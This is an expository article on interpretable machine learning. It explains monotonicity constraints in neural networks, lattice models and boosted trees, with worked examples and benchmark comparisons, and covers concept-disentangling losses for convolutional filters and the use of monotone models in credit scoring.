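# Monotonicity constraints and concept-disentangling losses in interpretable machine learning

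## What it means to make one part of a model readable

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how people can understand models that a computer has fitted to data. A model is a function that computes an output from inputs, such as the figures on a loan application or the pixels of a photograph. The computation uses parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts to make the outputs match known examples. A linear regression may have ten parameters, but a neural network, which passes its input through successive layers of simple computing units, can have millions, too many for anyone to follow one by one.

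Two families of methods try to make part of a network readable by changing how it is trained, though neither promises an understanding of the whole network. One forces the output to move in only one direction as the value of a chosen input or internal unit rises. The other adds terms to an image network's training loss so that each internal unit responds to one thing that people can name.

### Parts and wholes

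In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished simulatability, which concerns the entire model, from decomposability, which concerns its individual components. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and calculate the output in reasonable time, as with a small decision tree. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation be meaningful on its own. Nobody can hold a linear regression with 300 inputs in mind, but a reader can still learn from the coefficient on income how much the prediction changes per unit of income while the other inputs stay the same. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* uses much the same example, and reserves the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very sparse regressions and very short trees, if it applies to anything. A coefficient is useful only if the reader also understands its input, and *Explainable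 Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) includes the requirement that inputs be understandable in its definition of decomposability.

In a regression, the effect of an input is a single coefficient, but in a neural network it is a property of the whole function and can differ from one loan applicant to the next. A unit inside an image network is more literally a part of the model, because one can isolate and observe it.

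In post-hoc interpretation, a researcher studies part of a model after training and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher might collect the photographs that most strongly activate a given unit and find that they have nothing obvious in common, but can only report this, not fix it. Interpretability by design instead restricts what training can produce. Monotonicity constraints and concept-disentangling losses both belong mainly to this second approach, but they can still leave some post-hoc work. If training pushes a unit towards a single concept without specifying which, someone still has to inspect the trained unit to find out.

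In one sentence of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a short survey of the field, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) give a monotonicity constraint and a modified loss function for disentangling the concepts in a convolutional network as examples of approaches that make the parts of a model more interpretable. For the constraint, they cite Sill's "Monotonic networks" (1998), which describes a network whose structure prevents its output from moving in the wrong direction. For the loss, they cite the 2018 conference version of *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017), which ties each unit of a late layer to one part of an object. The survey does not develop the comparison, but a longer survey with the same main title, by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), offers a reason for it. It defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints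 that make it easier for people to understand, and it lists both monotonicity and disentanglement among the possible constraints.

### Monotone and partially monotone functions

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input, while all the others stay the same, never lowers the output. (If it never raises the output the function is monotone in the other direction, and flipping the sign of the input turns one case into the other.) For several inputs at once, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, split the inputs into a chosen group a and the remainder b. The function f is partially monotone, with respect to a, if

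f(a, b) ≤ f(a′, b) for every b and every pair with a ≤ a′,

where a ≤ a′ means that no entry of a exceeds the matching entry of a′. Nothing restricts the effect of b. For a differentiable function the condition amounts to saying that the slope of f in each chosen input is never negative anywhere in the input range.

In an invented example, a lender scores loan applicants using their income x, in thousands, and their number k of open credit accounts. The lender wants the score never to fall as income rises, but sets no such requirement for accounts, since very few may mean a limited credit history and very many may mean financial strain. Two scores to compare are f = x − 2(k − 4)² and g = x(6 − k)/2.

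| Score | Income | 1 account | 4 accounts | 7 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 40 | 22 | 40 | 22 |
| f | 50 | 32 | 50 | 32 |
| g | 40 | 100 | 40 | −20 |
| g | 50 | 125 | 50 | −25 |

The score f is partially monotone: ten thousand more in income always adds ten points, while adding accounts first raises the score and then lowers it. The score g is not, because its slope in income, (6 − k)/2, turns negative beyond six accounts. An applicant with seven accounts therefore loses five points by earning ten thousand more. An auditor who tested only people with six accounts or fewer would miss this.

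Varying one input at a time can miss violations of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending, in which four of the thirteen inputs should have a monotone effect. For one person in the data, the curve for each of these four inputs, varied alone, looked monotone. Yet the team found a second profile that the network scored higher, even though it was no higher on any of the four inputs and identical on the other nine.

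Monotonicity lets a reader know the direction of an input's effect in every case. *Interpretable Set Functions* (2018) gives the example of predicting a product's sales. However complicated the learned function, the user knows that better reviews will never reduce the prediction. Monotonicity doesn't reveal how large the effect is or how it depends on the other inputs. A linear coefficient gives all of that, but requires a much more rigid model.

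### Filters, concepts and entanglement

A convolutional network (CNN) processes an image with small learned detectors called filters, which its layers slide over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The grid of sums for one image, usually with negative values set to zero, is the filter's feature map. Later layers slide their filters over the feature maps of earlier layers, so they detect more elaborate patterns. Zhang and colleagues note that filters in low layers usually detect simple textures, and that filters in high layers are more likely to detect parts of objects.

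Filters in higher layers are more likely to represent a single object part, but they don't do so reliably. The paper's opening example is a high-layer filter that responds to both a cat's head and its legs. For a photograph of a whole cat, the filter's feature map has two bright patches, and the filter still responds when the cat's head is hidden behind a sofa. A strong activation can therefore mean a head, legs or both, so knowing that this filter contributed to the answer "cat" isn't enough to tell which part of the animal the answer depended on.

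In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name. Zhang and colleagues use six kinds from Bau and colleagues: objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. A layer's latent space has one axis for each unit, and an image's coordinates are the activations of those units. A layer of 512 units therefore represents each image as a point with 512 coordinates. Ideally, each axis would correspond to one concept. A unit is entangled if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work, in which one unit responds to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. A concept is also called entangled when it is spread over many units.

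Rudin and colleagues write the opposite condition as an equation, in which the signal about a concept that passes through its own unit should equal the signal about that concept in the whole layer. A unit that detects lamps well does not meet this condition if other units also carry information about lamps. A disentangling loss is a training objective that pushes a network towards meeting the condition. Some versions need labelled examples of each concept. The loss of Zhang and colleagues needs no labels for parts, so training, rather than the researcher, determines which part each filter detects.

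*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) says that a unit matches a person's concept of size if every change to an object that raises its size in that person's judgement also raises the unit's activation, by any amount. This definition brings concept-disentangling losses close to monotonicity constraints, because it makes the meaning of a concept unit a kind of monotonicity too. The difficulty is that it uses human judgement, which has no formula, in place of a measured input.

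### Construction, penalty and certificate

A constraint can bind a model more or less tightly. Rudin and colleagues combine a soft and a hard form in one training problem: find the f that minimises

average prediction loss + C × interpretability penalty(f), subject to an interpretability constraint on f.

The penalty discourages a property without ruling it out, and C sets how much prediction loss the designer will accept for a smaller penalty. The constraint after "subject to" must always hold. If the form of the model enforces it for any trained weights, it is guaranteed by construction.

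Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call monotonicity by construction hard and monotonicity through a penalty soft. They note that designers usually compute the penalty on samples from the dataset, so it acts only where there are data. If nobody in the lender's records has more than six accounts, the score g from the table incurs no penalty, and its fault appears with the first applicant who has seven. Construction avoids this problem but restricts the designer to particular architectures, which can be awkward to train or too narrow to fit the data.

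A third option is to train the network freely or with a penalty, then prove that the property holds over the whole input range. Such a proof is called a certificate. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) does this for smooth networks, using a bound on how fast the slope can change. If the slope in income is 0.6 at some point and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it cannot turn negative within a distance of 0.3. The property is proved once such neighbourhoods cover the whole range.

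Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units (units that pass on a positive sum and replace a negative one by zero). He notes that earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already established this. A counterexample to monotonicity is quick to verify, but no known method can always confirm in a reasonable time that none exists. For the proof, Wurm turns any logical formula of a standard type into a network h(z) that is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution and positive somewhere if it has one. He then adds an input t and takes as output h(z) − t, or zero if that is negative. Wherever h(z) is positive, raising t from zero lowers the output. The new network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast general check for monotonicity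 would also quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution.

This result concerns the worst case, and a particular small network may be easy to certify. Still, Wurm concludes that it is reasonable to build monotonicity into the model or repair violations during training, especially in fields where regulation requires monotonicity, such as credit scoring and insurance pricing.

The three options for monotonicity are not all available for concepts. A disentangling loss is a penalty, but certifying that a filter responds only to cats' heads would require a mathematical definition of a cat's head that covers every possible image.

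### Measuring the cost and the gain

The drop in accuracy due to a constraint is the test accuracy of a model trained without it, minus the accuracy of the same model trained with it. If a network classifies 91.0% of test cases correctly without the constraint and 89.5% with it, the drop is 1.5 percentage points. Both models need the same architecture, training data and tuning effort, or the difference may partly reflect those factors. Training is also partly random, so if repeated runs of one model differ by a point, a half-point drop between a single pair of runs is weak evidence that the constraint reduces accuracy.

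Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary versions of their four networks on the same images, with pre-trained weights in both cases, which is the right kind of comparison. But they also added a convolutional layer to the interpretable versions, so a strict baseline would need that layer too. Comparing two constrained methods doesn't show how the constraint itself affects accuracy. For example, Liu and colleagues report higher accuracy than Deep Lattice Networks, an earlier design that is also monotone.

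A constraint can improve a model's accuracy on new data. It cannot improve the best achievable fit to the training data, because it shrinks the set of functions that training can choose from. Liu and colleagues expect accuracy on new data to improve when the imposed pattern agrees with the truth. Zhang and colleagues concede that their design may reduce accuracy slightly.

Rudin and colleagues go further and argue that there is no evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, partly because people who understand a model can find and fix its faults. Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off an artefact of model design. Even if both are right that a good interpretable model can usually be found, adding a given constraint to a given network could still reduce its accuracy.

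A gain in readability is much harder to measure than a change in accuracy. Accuracy can be checked against correct labels, but, as Molnar and colleagues point out, nobody knows what the correct explanation looks like. Researchers instead use mathematical proxies, such as the number of non-zero coefficients, or experiments with people. Even decomposability has no standard measurement procedure, so *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) devised its own, a survey with questions about how a formula behaves as one of its variables changes.

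Researchers disagree about what "interpretability" means. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, tabulate definitions from thirteen works. One equates interpretability with explainability, while another makes it depend on the reader, so a model may be interpretable to one person but not to another. *GFGE* (2026), which attempts to unify explanation methods, finds three incompatible positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. Rudin and colleagues doubt that a single best definition is possible and recommend choosing a measure that suits the problem, much as one chooses among measures of accuracy.

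Monotonicity has an advantage over most properties because it is exactly defined, and a model either satisfies the definition or does not. How much it helps a loan officer still has to be tested in experiments with loan officers. For a filter, even the property itself has to be measured by a proxy. Zhang and colleagues had to choose datasets in which people had already marked heads, legs and other landmarks, so that they could compare the filters with those marks.

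## Monotonic networks and their successors: monotone by construction

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity by construction is to forbid negative weights. Each unit in an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed curve, the activation function. When no weight is negative, the sum cannot fall as an input rises. If the activation function never falls either, neither does the unit's output. The same is true of the units in each later layer, so the network's final output cannot fall as an input rises. Biases may take any value, as *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes in its version of this proof, because adding a constant doesn't change a slope.

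Runje and Shankaranarayana (*Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, 2022) date the technique to 1993 and give a version for partially monotone functions. Training adjusts an unrestricted number w for each weight. In the first layer, the network uses |w| as the weight for an input that should raise the output, −|w| for one that should lower it, and w for one with no requirement. Every later layer uses |w|. In the lender's network, income would get |w| and the number of open accounts would keep w. Because the restriction is part of the formula, gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of parameters to reduce the loss) works as it does for any other network.

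### Why ReLU units allow only convex functions

With ReLU units, the most common kind, this recipe can produce only convex functions, as Sartor and colleagues point out. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. With a single input, that means the slope can grow but never shrink. ReLU is convex because its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does passing a convex function through a ReLU, so the network stays convex however many layers it has. A lender could use it to model increasing returns to income but not diminishing ones, which are usually more plausible.

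Runje and Shankaranarayana illustrate this with f(x) = x³ between −1 and 1, which rises everywhere but flattens out as it approaches zero from the left. Going from 2 hidden units to 32 barely improved the fit of a non-negative ReLU network. More units cannot help because the network is convex, so its value at −0.5 is at most the average of its values at −1 and 0. The true values at −1, −0.5 and 0 are −1, −0.125 and 0. If the network is within e of the truth at all three points, its value at −0.5 is at least −0.125 − e and at most −0.5 + e. So e is at least 0.1875, whatever the size of the network.

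Older monotone networks avoided the problem by using the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that is convex on its lower half and concave on its upper half. Runje and Shankaranarayana reproduce a theorem by Daniels and Velikova that sigmoid networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function of k inputs with at most k hidden layers. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, and gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to the slope, so units that start on a flat part hardly learn. Sartor and colleagues add that the output of such a network is bounded above and below. The network therefore cannot continue a rising trend far beyond the last example in the data.

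### Sill's maxima and minima

Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, avoided activation functions altogether. The first layer of his 1998 design computes linear functions of the inputs, with positive weights for inputs that should raise the output. He divided these functions into groups. Each group outputs the largest of its members, and the network outputs the smallest of the group values:

y = min over groups k of max over members j of (w⁽ᵏʲ⁾ · x − t⁽ᵏʲ⁾),

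where each w is a list of weights and each t a threshold. To keep a weight positive, Sill wrote it as e^z and let training adjust z freely, with −e^z for an input that should lower the output. If every linear function in a group rises with income, then so does the largest of them, and so does the smallest of several such maxima.

A network with one input and two groups is enough to show what the combination adds:

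f(x) = min(max(x, 3x − 4), 0.5x + 2).

| x | x | 3x − 4 | Maximum of group 1 | Group 2: 0.5x + 2 | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The output is x up to x = 2, 3x − 4 between 2 and 2.4, and 0.5x + 2 from 2.4 onwards. The slopes are 1, 3 and 0.5, all positive, so f is monotone. The slope increases at 2, so f is not concave, and decreases at 2.4, so f is not convex. In general, the maximum within a group creates the convex bends, and the minimum across groups creates the concave ones.

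Let m be a continuous function of D inputs between 0 and 1, monotone in all of them and with bounded slope. Sill proved that for any tolerance ε, some monotonic network stays within ε of m everywhere. The proof lays a grid with spacing δ over the inputs and gives each grid point p its own group, made up of one flat function at height m(p) and D steep ones. Each steep function corresponds to one input and exceeds m(p) once that input passes its value at p. If no input of x is higher than at p, the group outputs exactly m(p). If some input is higher by δ or more, a steep function raises the group's output above the largest value of m, so the group no longer affects the network's minimum over groups.

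Any input x lies in some grid cell. The group at the cell's upper corner outputs m(upper corner), so the minimum over groups is at most that. No group outputs less than m(lower corner). The network's output therefore lies between the values of m at the two corners, and so does m(x), because m is monotone. The corners are δ apart in each of D inputs, so the two values differ by at most Dδα, which is smaller than ε if the grid is fine enough.

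The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it is practical. With ten inputs and ten grid values for each, the construction needs ten billion groups. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent will find good weights for a network of manageable size.

### The bond-rating experiment

Sill tested the design on 196 corporate bonds, predicting each bond's Standard & Poor's rating from ten financial ratios of the issuing firm. He converted the ratings to integers from 1 to 16 and trained on squared error. He averaged the results over 200 different splits of the data into 150 training and 46 test examples. The ranges below cover the network sizes he tried.

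| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 3.45 | 4.09 |
| Standard networks, trained to the end | 0.65–1.83 | 4.22–5.57 |
| Standard networks, early stopping | 2.13–2.46 | 3.77–3.86 |
| Monotonic networks | 2.44–2.78 | 3.43–3.71 |

The standard networks fitted the training bonds much better than the monotonic networks did, but predicted new bonds less accurately. Early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out examples, removed much, but not all, of this overfitting. The largest monotonic network, with five groups of five linear functions, had the lowest test error of any model.

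It is harder to say how much of the advantage came from the constraint. The early-stopped networks trained on 110 bonds, because Sill set aside 40 to decide when to stop, while the monotonic networks trained on all 150. The monotonic networks also started from the fitted linear model with small random changes, while the standard networks started from small random weights. The smallest monotonic network beat the best early-stopped one by 0.06, and each figure had a reported uncertainty of 0.07.

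The experiment is also an odd case for interpretability, because the Wall Street firm that donated the data did not disclose what the ten ratios were. A reader of the trained network would know for certain whether the predicted rating rises or falls with each ratio, but not what the ratio measures. Without that information, Sill couldn't set the direction of each effect from financial knowledge, so he took it from the sign of the corresponding weight in the linear model.

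Sill's networks have proved hard to train. At any one training example, a single linear function determines the output, and training adjusts only that function because the others have zero gradient. At x = 4 in the example above, training would change 0.5x + 2 and leave the other two functions alone. A function that determines the output at no training example is never adjusted. Igel's *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) identifies these zero gradients as the reason the original design often gets stuck in training, and replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth, strictly increasing versions, so that every linear function has some influence on the output.

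A more recent variant, the Max-Monotone Network in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), puts a small monotone network after each maximum and adds a branch that takes the largest raw input. Its approximation proof sets all the small networks to the identity function and ignores the extra branch, which reduces the network to Sill's grid. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that the additions let the network represent more functions. Any benefit would have to come from easier training or a smaller network.

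### Lattices and calibrators

Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, took a route that has little to do with weights and units. Their model stores output values in a table and interpolates between them. Suppose a lender uses income a and years in the current job b, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The smallest such table, or lattice, has four entries, one for each corner of the square:

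f(a, b) = (1 − a)(1 − b)θ₀₀ + a(1 − b)θ₁₀ + (1 − a)bθ₀₁ + abθ₁₁.

The slope in income is (1 − b)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + b(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁), a weighted average of two differences between table entries. It is non-negative for every applicant exactly when θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁. A training procedure can enforce these two inequalities directly instead of checking the slope for infinitely many applicants.

A four-entry lattice is linear in income when b is fixed. This is too crude on its own, because an extra ten thousand matters more to someone earning twenty thousand than to someone earning two hundred thousand. A calibrator captures this difference by transforming one input, here income, before it enters the lattice. The calibrator is a curve made of straight pieces, and it is monotone if its values at the joints are in increasing order. People can plot the curve to inspect it.

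The drawback is size, because a lattice with two values per input has 2ᴰ entries for D inputs, or 65,536 for sixteen inputs and about 268 million for twenty-eight. Gupta's team presented the method for low-dimensional problems, and its case studies used up to sixteen inputs and up to hundreds of millions of training examples. In *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, Milani Fard, Canini and colleagues (2016) handled larger problems by adding up many small lattices, each using only a few of the inputs, and devised an algorithm to choose which inputs go together.

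*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) then stacked these pieces into networks that alternate layers of linear combinations of the inputs, groups of lattices, and calibrators. Each layer has monotonicity constraints, and since a chain of monotone functions is monotone, the entire network is too. The depth makes the model more flexible but harder to read. In a single lattice, each table entry is the prediction for a particular kind of applicant. A lattice in the middle of a deep network has mixtures of inputs along its axes, so its entries don't correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.

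Runje and Shankaranarayana wrote that deep lattice networks were the monotone method most widely used in practice at the time, but criticised them as rigid and needing very many parameters.

### Repairing the activations

Runje and Shankaranarayana themselves went back to non-negative weights and looked for a way to keep the ReLU. Their solution uses three activation functions in each layer, all derived from one. For ReLU, these are

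- max(z, 0), the ReLU itself, which is convex
- min(z, 0), its mirror image through the origin, which is concave
- z cut off below −1 and above 1, which is flat at both ends.

All three are non-decreasing, so the network remains monotone, and mixing them allows the slope to shrink as well as grow. With this mixture, adding units did improve the fit to x³. A designer can also use only the convex or only the concave kind for a given input, for instance to require diminishing returns to income. Inputs without a monotonicity requirement can pass through an ordinary network before entering the monotone part.

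The approximation theorem for this design has the same limit of k layers for k inputs. Its proof uses only the activation function that is flat at both ends, because suitably scaled copies of it can approximate a step function. In the experiments, networks that mostly used the other two functions were easier to train and more accurate, so the proof relies on the function that the successful networks used least.

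Sartor and colleagues later showed that the activation function doesn't need two flat ends. If z = αx − 0.5, then max(min(z, 0) + 1, 0) is 0 for x below −0.5/α, 1 for x above 0.5/α, and a ramp in between. As α grows, the ramp becomes a step, so two layers with flat parts on opposite sides can do what the sigmoid did. The team proved that four layers with alternating activations can match any monotone set of data points exactly. Units in the first layer divide the input space with flat boundaries, and units in the second intersect the resulting regions. Each unit in the third marks the data points whose target value is at least that of a given point. The last layer adds up the differences between successive target values, none of which is negative.

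A stranger consequence concerns networks whose weights are all zero or negative. Two such layers in a row reverse the direction twice, so the result is still monotone. Writing the weights as −B and −A, with A and B non-negative, gives

−B · max(−Ax, 0) = B · min(Ax, 0),

which is a non-negative network with the mirrored activation. In a network with an even number of layers and ordinary ReLUs throughout, negative weights therefore produce the required alternation automatically. Four layers of non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function, while non-negative weights with the same ReLUs give only convex ones.

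These networks can fail to train. If the biases start at zero and the inputs are positive, every sum in the first layer is negative, so every ReLU outputs zero and the network doesn't learn. The version that Sartor and colleagues recommend lets each weight have either sign. It multiplies a positive weight by σ(x) and a negative weight by σ(−x), where σ is the activation function. Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises with x, just as a positive weight does with σ(x). The sign of a weight therefore determines only which side of the activation is flat, and it is learned during training.

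### Bounding the slope and adding a line

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, left the signs of the weights alone and limited their size. They began with a network g whose slope in each input always lies between −λ and λ, for some chosen number λ. Then they added a linear term for the inputs in the monotone group S:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the inputs in S).

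The added linear term has slope λ in each of these inputs, so the slope of f lies between 0 and 2λ. With λ = 2, for example, f rises at a rate of 0.5 where g falls at a rate of 1.5, and f is flat where g falls at its maximum rate of 2. The linear term is a residual connection, which carries the inputs around the network directly to the output.

The team bounds the slope of g by rescaling the weights. In each layer, they add up the absolute values of the weights leaving each unit and shrink those weights if the total exceeds the layer's limit. The layers' limits multiply to λ, so the whole network stays within the bound as long as the activation function never amplifies a change.

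The bound has to apply to each input separately. Other work commonly limits the length of the gradient instead. If the gradient of g had length at most λ, g could not fall at rate λ in two inputs at once, because a vector with both entries equal to −λ has length of about 1.41λ. Then f could never be flat in two monotone inputs at the same point, and the network could not represent many monotone functions.

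A similar difficulty rules out ReLU inside g. To make f flat, g has to fall at the maximum rate, but ReLU networks with rescaled weights tend to lose slope from layer to layer. With a slope limit of 1, they cannot represent |x|. Nolte and colleagues instead used GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the values within small groups of units. Sorting reorders values without shrinking differences, so it preserves slopes. An earlier theorem shows that GroupSort networks can approximate any function within the slope limit if the weights are rescaled slightly differently. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that no such proof exists for the rescaling they preferred, though they had not found a function that networks using it couldn't fit.

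They developed the design for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which has to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. One sign of an interesting collision is a heavy particle that travels about a centimetre before it decays. An ordinary network trained on simulated collisions learned to reject candidates with very large displacements, because some uninteresting candidates in the training data also had them. Physicists looking for unknown particles don't want to discard such outliers. With a monotone requirement on displacement and momentum, the network kept nearly the same share of genuine decays for all particle lifetimes above a few picoseconds. The requirement led to a loss of a few percent of genuine decays overall, which the team considered acceptable. LHCb was already using the network to collect data in 2022.

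### Benchmark scores

Most work on these designs uses the same few public datasets, including COMPAS, Loan Defaulter (28 inputs, 5 of them monotone), Heart Disease (13 inputs, 2 monotone) and Auto MPG (7 inputs, 3 monotone), which covers the fuel economy of 398 cars. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the classification tasks and mean squared error for Auto MPG, where lower is better. Sartor and colleagues compiled the first six rows. The last two come from *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), whose networks have a separate monotone curve on every connection.

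| Design | COMPAS | Loan Defaulter | Heart Disease | Auto MPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 10.31 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 64.9 | 75 | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 65.1 | 86 | 13.34 |
| Three activations | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 | 8.37 |
| Bounded slope plus linear term | 69.3 | 65.4 | 90 | 7.58 |
| Activation chosen by weight sign | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 7.34 |
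| Smooth min-max network | 69.5 | 65.4 | 88.5 | 7.51 |
| Monotone curve on each connection | 69.6 | 65.5 | 89.6 | 6.7 |

On COMPAS and Loan Defaulter, the plain sigmoid network described earlier is within 0.3 points of the best result. The newer designs do better on Auto MPG, but the 6.7 result has an uncertainty of 4.2, which Krasnov and colleagues themselves say is too large for a firm comparison. They report leads of 0.1 points on COMPAS and 0.02 on Loan Defaulter, but their table omits the design by Sartor and colleagues, which did better on Heart Disease.

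Such small differences may not reflect the designs at all. Runje and Shankaranarayana list a non-negative network at 67.3% on COMPAS, taken from the earlier tables of Liu and colleagues, while Sartor and colleagues list one at 69.3%. That two-point gap may come from different activation functions or tuning, but it is larger than the gap between the best and worst designs in the table. Runje and Shankaranarayana also averaged the best five of ten runs for their own method, which raises its reported accuracy. COMPAS has only 6,172 records. If a fifth of them served as the test set, random selection of test cases alone would give each accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points, though designs tested on the same people share part of that error.

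The differences in size are much clearer. On COMPAS, the min-max network had 42,000 parameters and the deep lattice network about 31,000. Runje and Shankaranarayana used 2,317, and Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy with 37. A network with 37 parameters is small enough to write out on a page, which may help readability as much as the monotonicity constraint does.

### What the constraint costs

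None of these benchmark tables includes the same network without its monotonicity constraint. Two recent experiments do make that comparison, both on images.

In *MonoCon*, Gokhale (2025) attached a small monotone network to the end of an image network and trained the two together on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 77.01%, which is 1.31 points lower than the 78.32% reached with an identical attachment without the constraint. Gokhale does not report how much accuracy varied between runs. The attachment combined non-negative weights with leaky ReLU, a convex activation function, so it could compute only convex functions. Part of the drop may come from that restriction, which the designs of Runje and Shankaranarayana or Sartor and colleagues would have avoided.

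Krasnov and colleagues trained networks to compress artificial images of a bright spot into three numbers and then rebuild the images. Reconstruction error was 12.1 with monotone curves and 5.8 with unrestricted ones, even though the team had generated the images so that every pixel brightens as any of three underlying quantities rises. The constraint applied to the compression as well as the rebuilding, and the inverse of a monotone function need not be monotone. For example, if two pixels have brightness p and p + q, recovering q means subtracting the first from the second, so the estimate of q has to fall as the first pixel brightens. The monotone network's three numbers did follow the true quantities more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for the unrestricted network.

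Sill's bond data, where the constraint came with better predictions, differ in having few examples, noisy ratings, and ratios that plausibly push a rating in one direction.

### What a reader can read off

All these designs guarantee the direction of an input's effect, but they allow the input to have no effect. A network with flat regions can give an applicant the same score at incomes of 40,000 and 60,000 and still be monotonic.

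A monotonicity constraint doesn't determine the size of an input's effect, which can depend on the other inputs. Suppose income x and savings s are measured on the same scale, and consider the scores x + s and min(x, s). Both are monotone in both inputs, and Sill's network can represent either. Under x + s, an extra unit of income always adds one point. Under min(x, s), it adds one point for an applicant whose savings exceed their income by at least one unit, and nothing for an applicant with no savings. In both cases, the constraint guarantees only that a raise won't lower the applicant's score.

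Some designs let a reader learn more. In Sill's network, a reader can find the linear function that determines an applicant's score and read its weights as the effects of small changes for that applicant. In the bounded-slope network, no monotone input can have a slope above 2λ. In a small lattice, a reader can see interactions directly in the entries. For example, if the entries for low and high income are 10 and 30 for new employees and 20 and 70 for long-standing ones, going from low to high income adds 20 points for new employees and 50 for long-standing ones.

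Krasnov and colleagues make a similar claim for their curves, which people can plot one connection at a time. In the first layer, each curve takes one named input. In the second layer, each curve takes a sum of many first-layer curves, so its shape describes the effect of a mixture of inputs. Their experiments measured accuracy and correlation but did not test whether anyone could use the plots to predict what the network would do.

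## Credit scoring with monotone effects

Lenders use statistical models to estimate an applicant's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. The estimates influence who gets a loan and, under the international Basel rules, how much capital a bank must hold. Koklev notes in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) that banks must also validate these models, document them and explain them to supervisors. A model that predicts lower risk for people with more debt is hard to defend to a supervisor, even if its predictions are good on average.

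In the United States, this pressure comes from general principles of model risk management. On 17 April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced the framework that had governed banks' practices since 2011 (Coleman, Stapleton and Naimon, 2026, *What Model Risk Guidance Update Means For Banks*). ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements and does not cover generative or agentic AI. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* explains that validation and monitoring remain central and that models supporting critical decisions get more scrutiny. Such guidance cannot require a bank to use monotone models, but a validator still needs something definite to check. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) argues that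 highly regulated sectors need models that are interpretable by design, and assesses interpretability partly through the effects of individual inputs.

Chen and Ye (2023) write in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* that nobody will accept even the most accurate model if it violates monotonicity. They are also concerned about applicants' incentives, because if a model treats a long payment delay as less serious than a short one, a borrower who is already late can improve their credit score by waiting another month to pay.

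### Boosted trees

Credit models often use gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants into groups through a series of splits, such as "two or more late payments", and assigns a value to each final group, or leaf. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. If every tree is monotone in the same direction for a given input, their sum is too.

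XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* shows that the user only has to specify a direction for each input. The setting (1, −1), for example, makes the output of a two-input model rise with the first input and fall with the second, and a 0 leaves an input unconstrained. XGBoost enforces these constraints as it grows each tree.

Checking each split in a tree separately isn't enough to ensure that predicted risk never falls as late payments increase. Suppose the first split separates applicants with at most one late payment from those with two or more, and the two groups get risk values of 0.2 and 0.6. The software can accept this split because the second group has the higher value, and it would reject the split if the values were reversed. Suppose the first group is then split by income, giving 0.5 for low incomes and 0.1 for high ones, while the second is split by employment,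 giving 0.9 for unemployed applicants and 0.3 for employed ones. An employed applicant with a low income would now go from 0.5 to 0.3 by making a second late payment, although neither of the later splits involved late payments.

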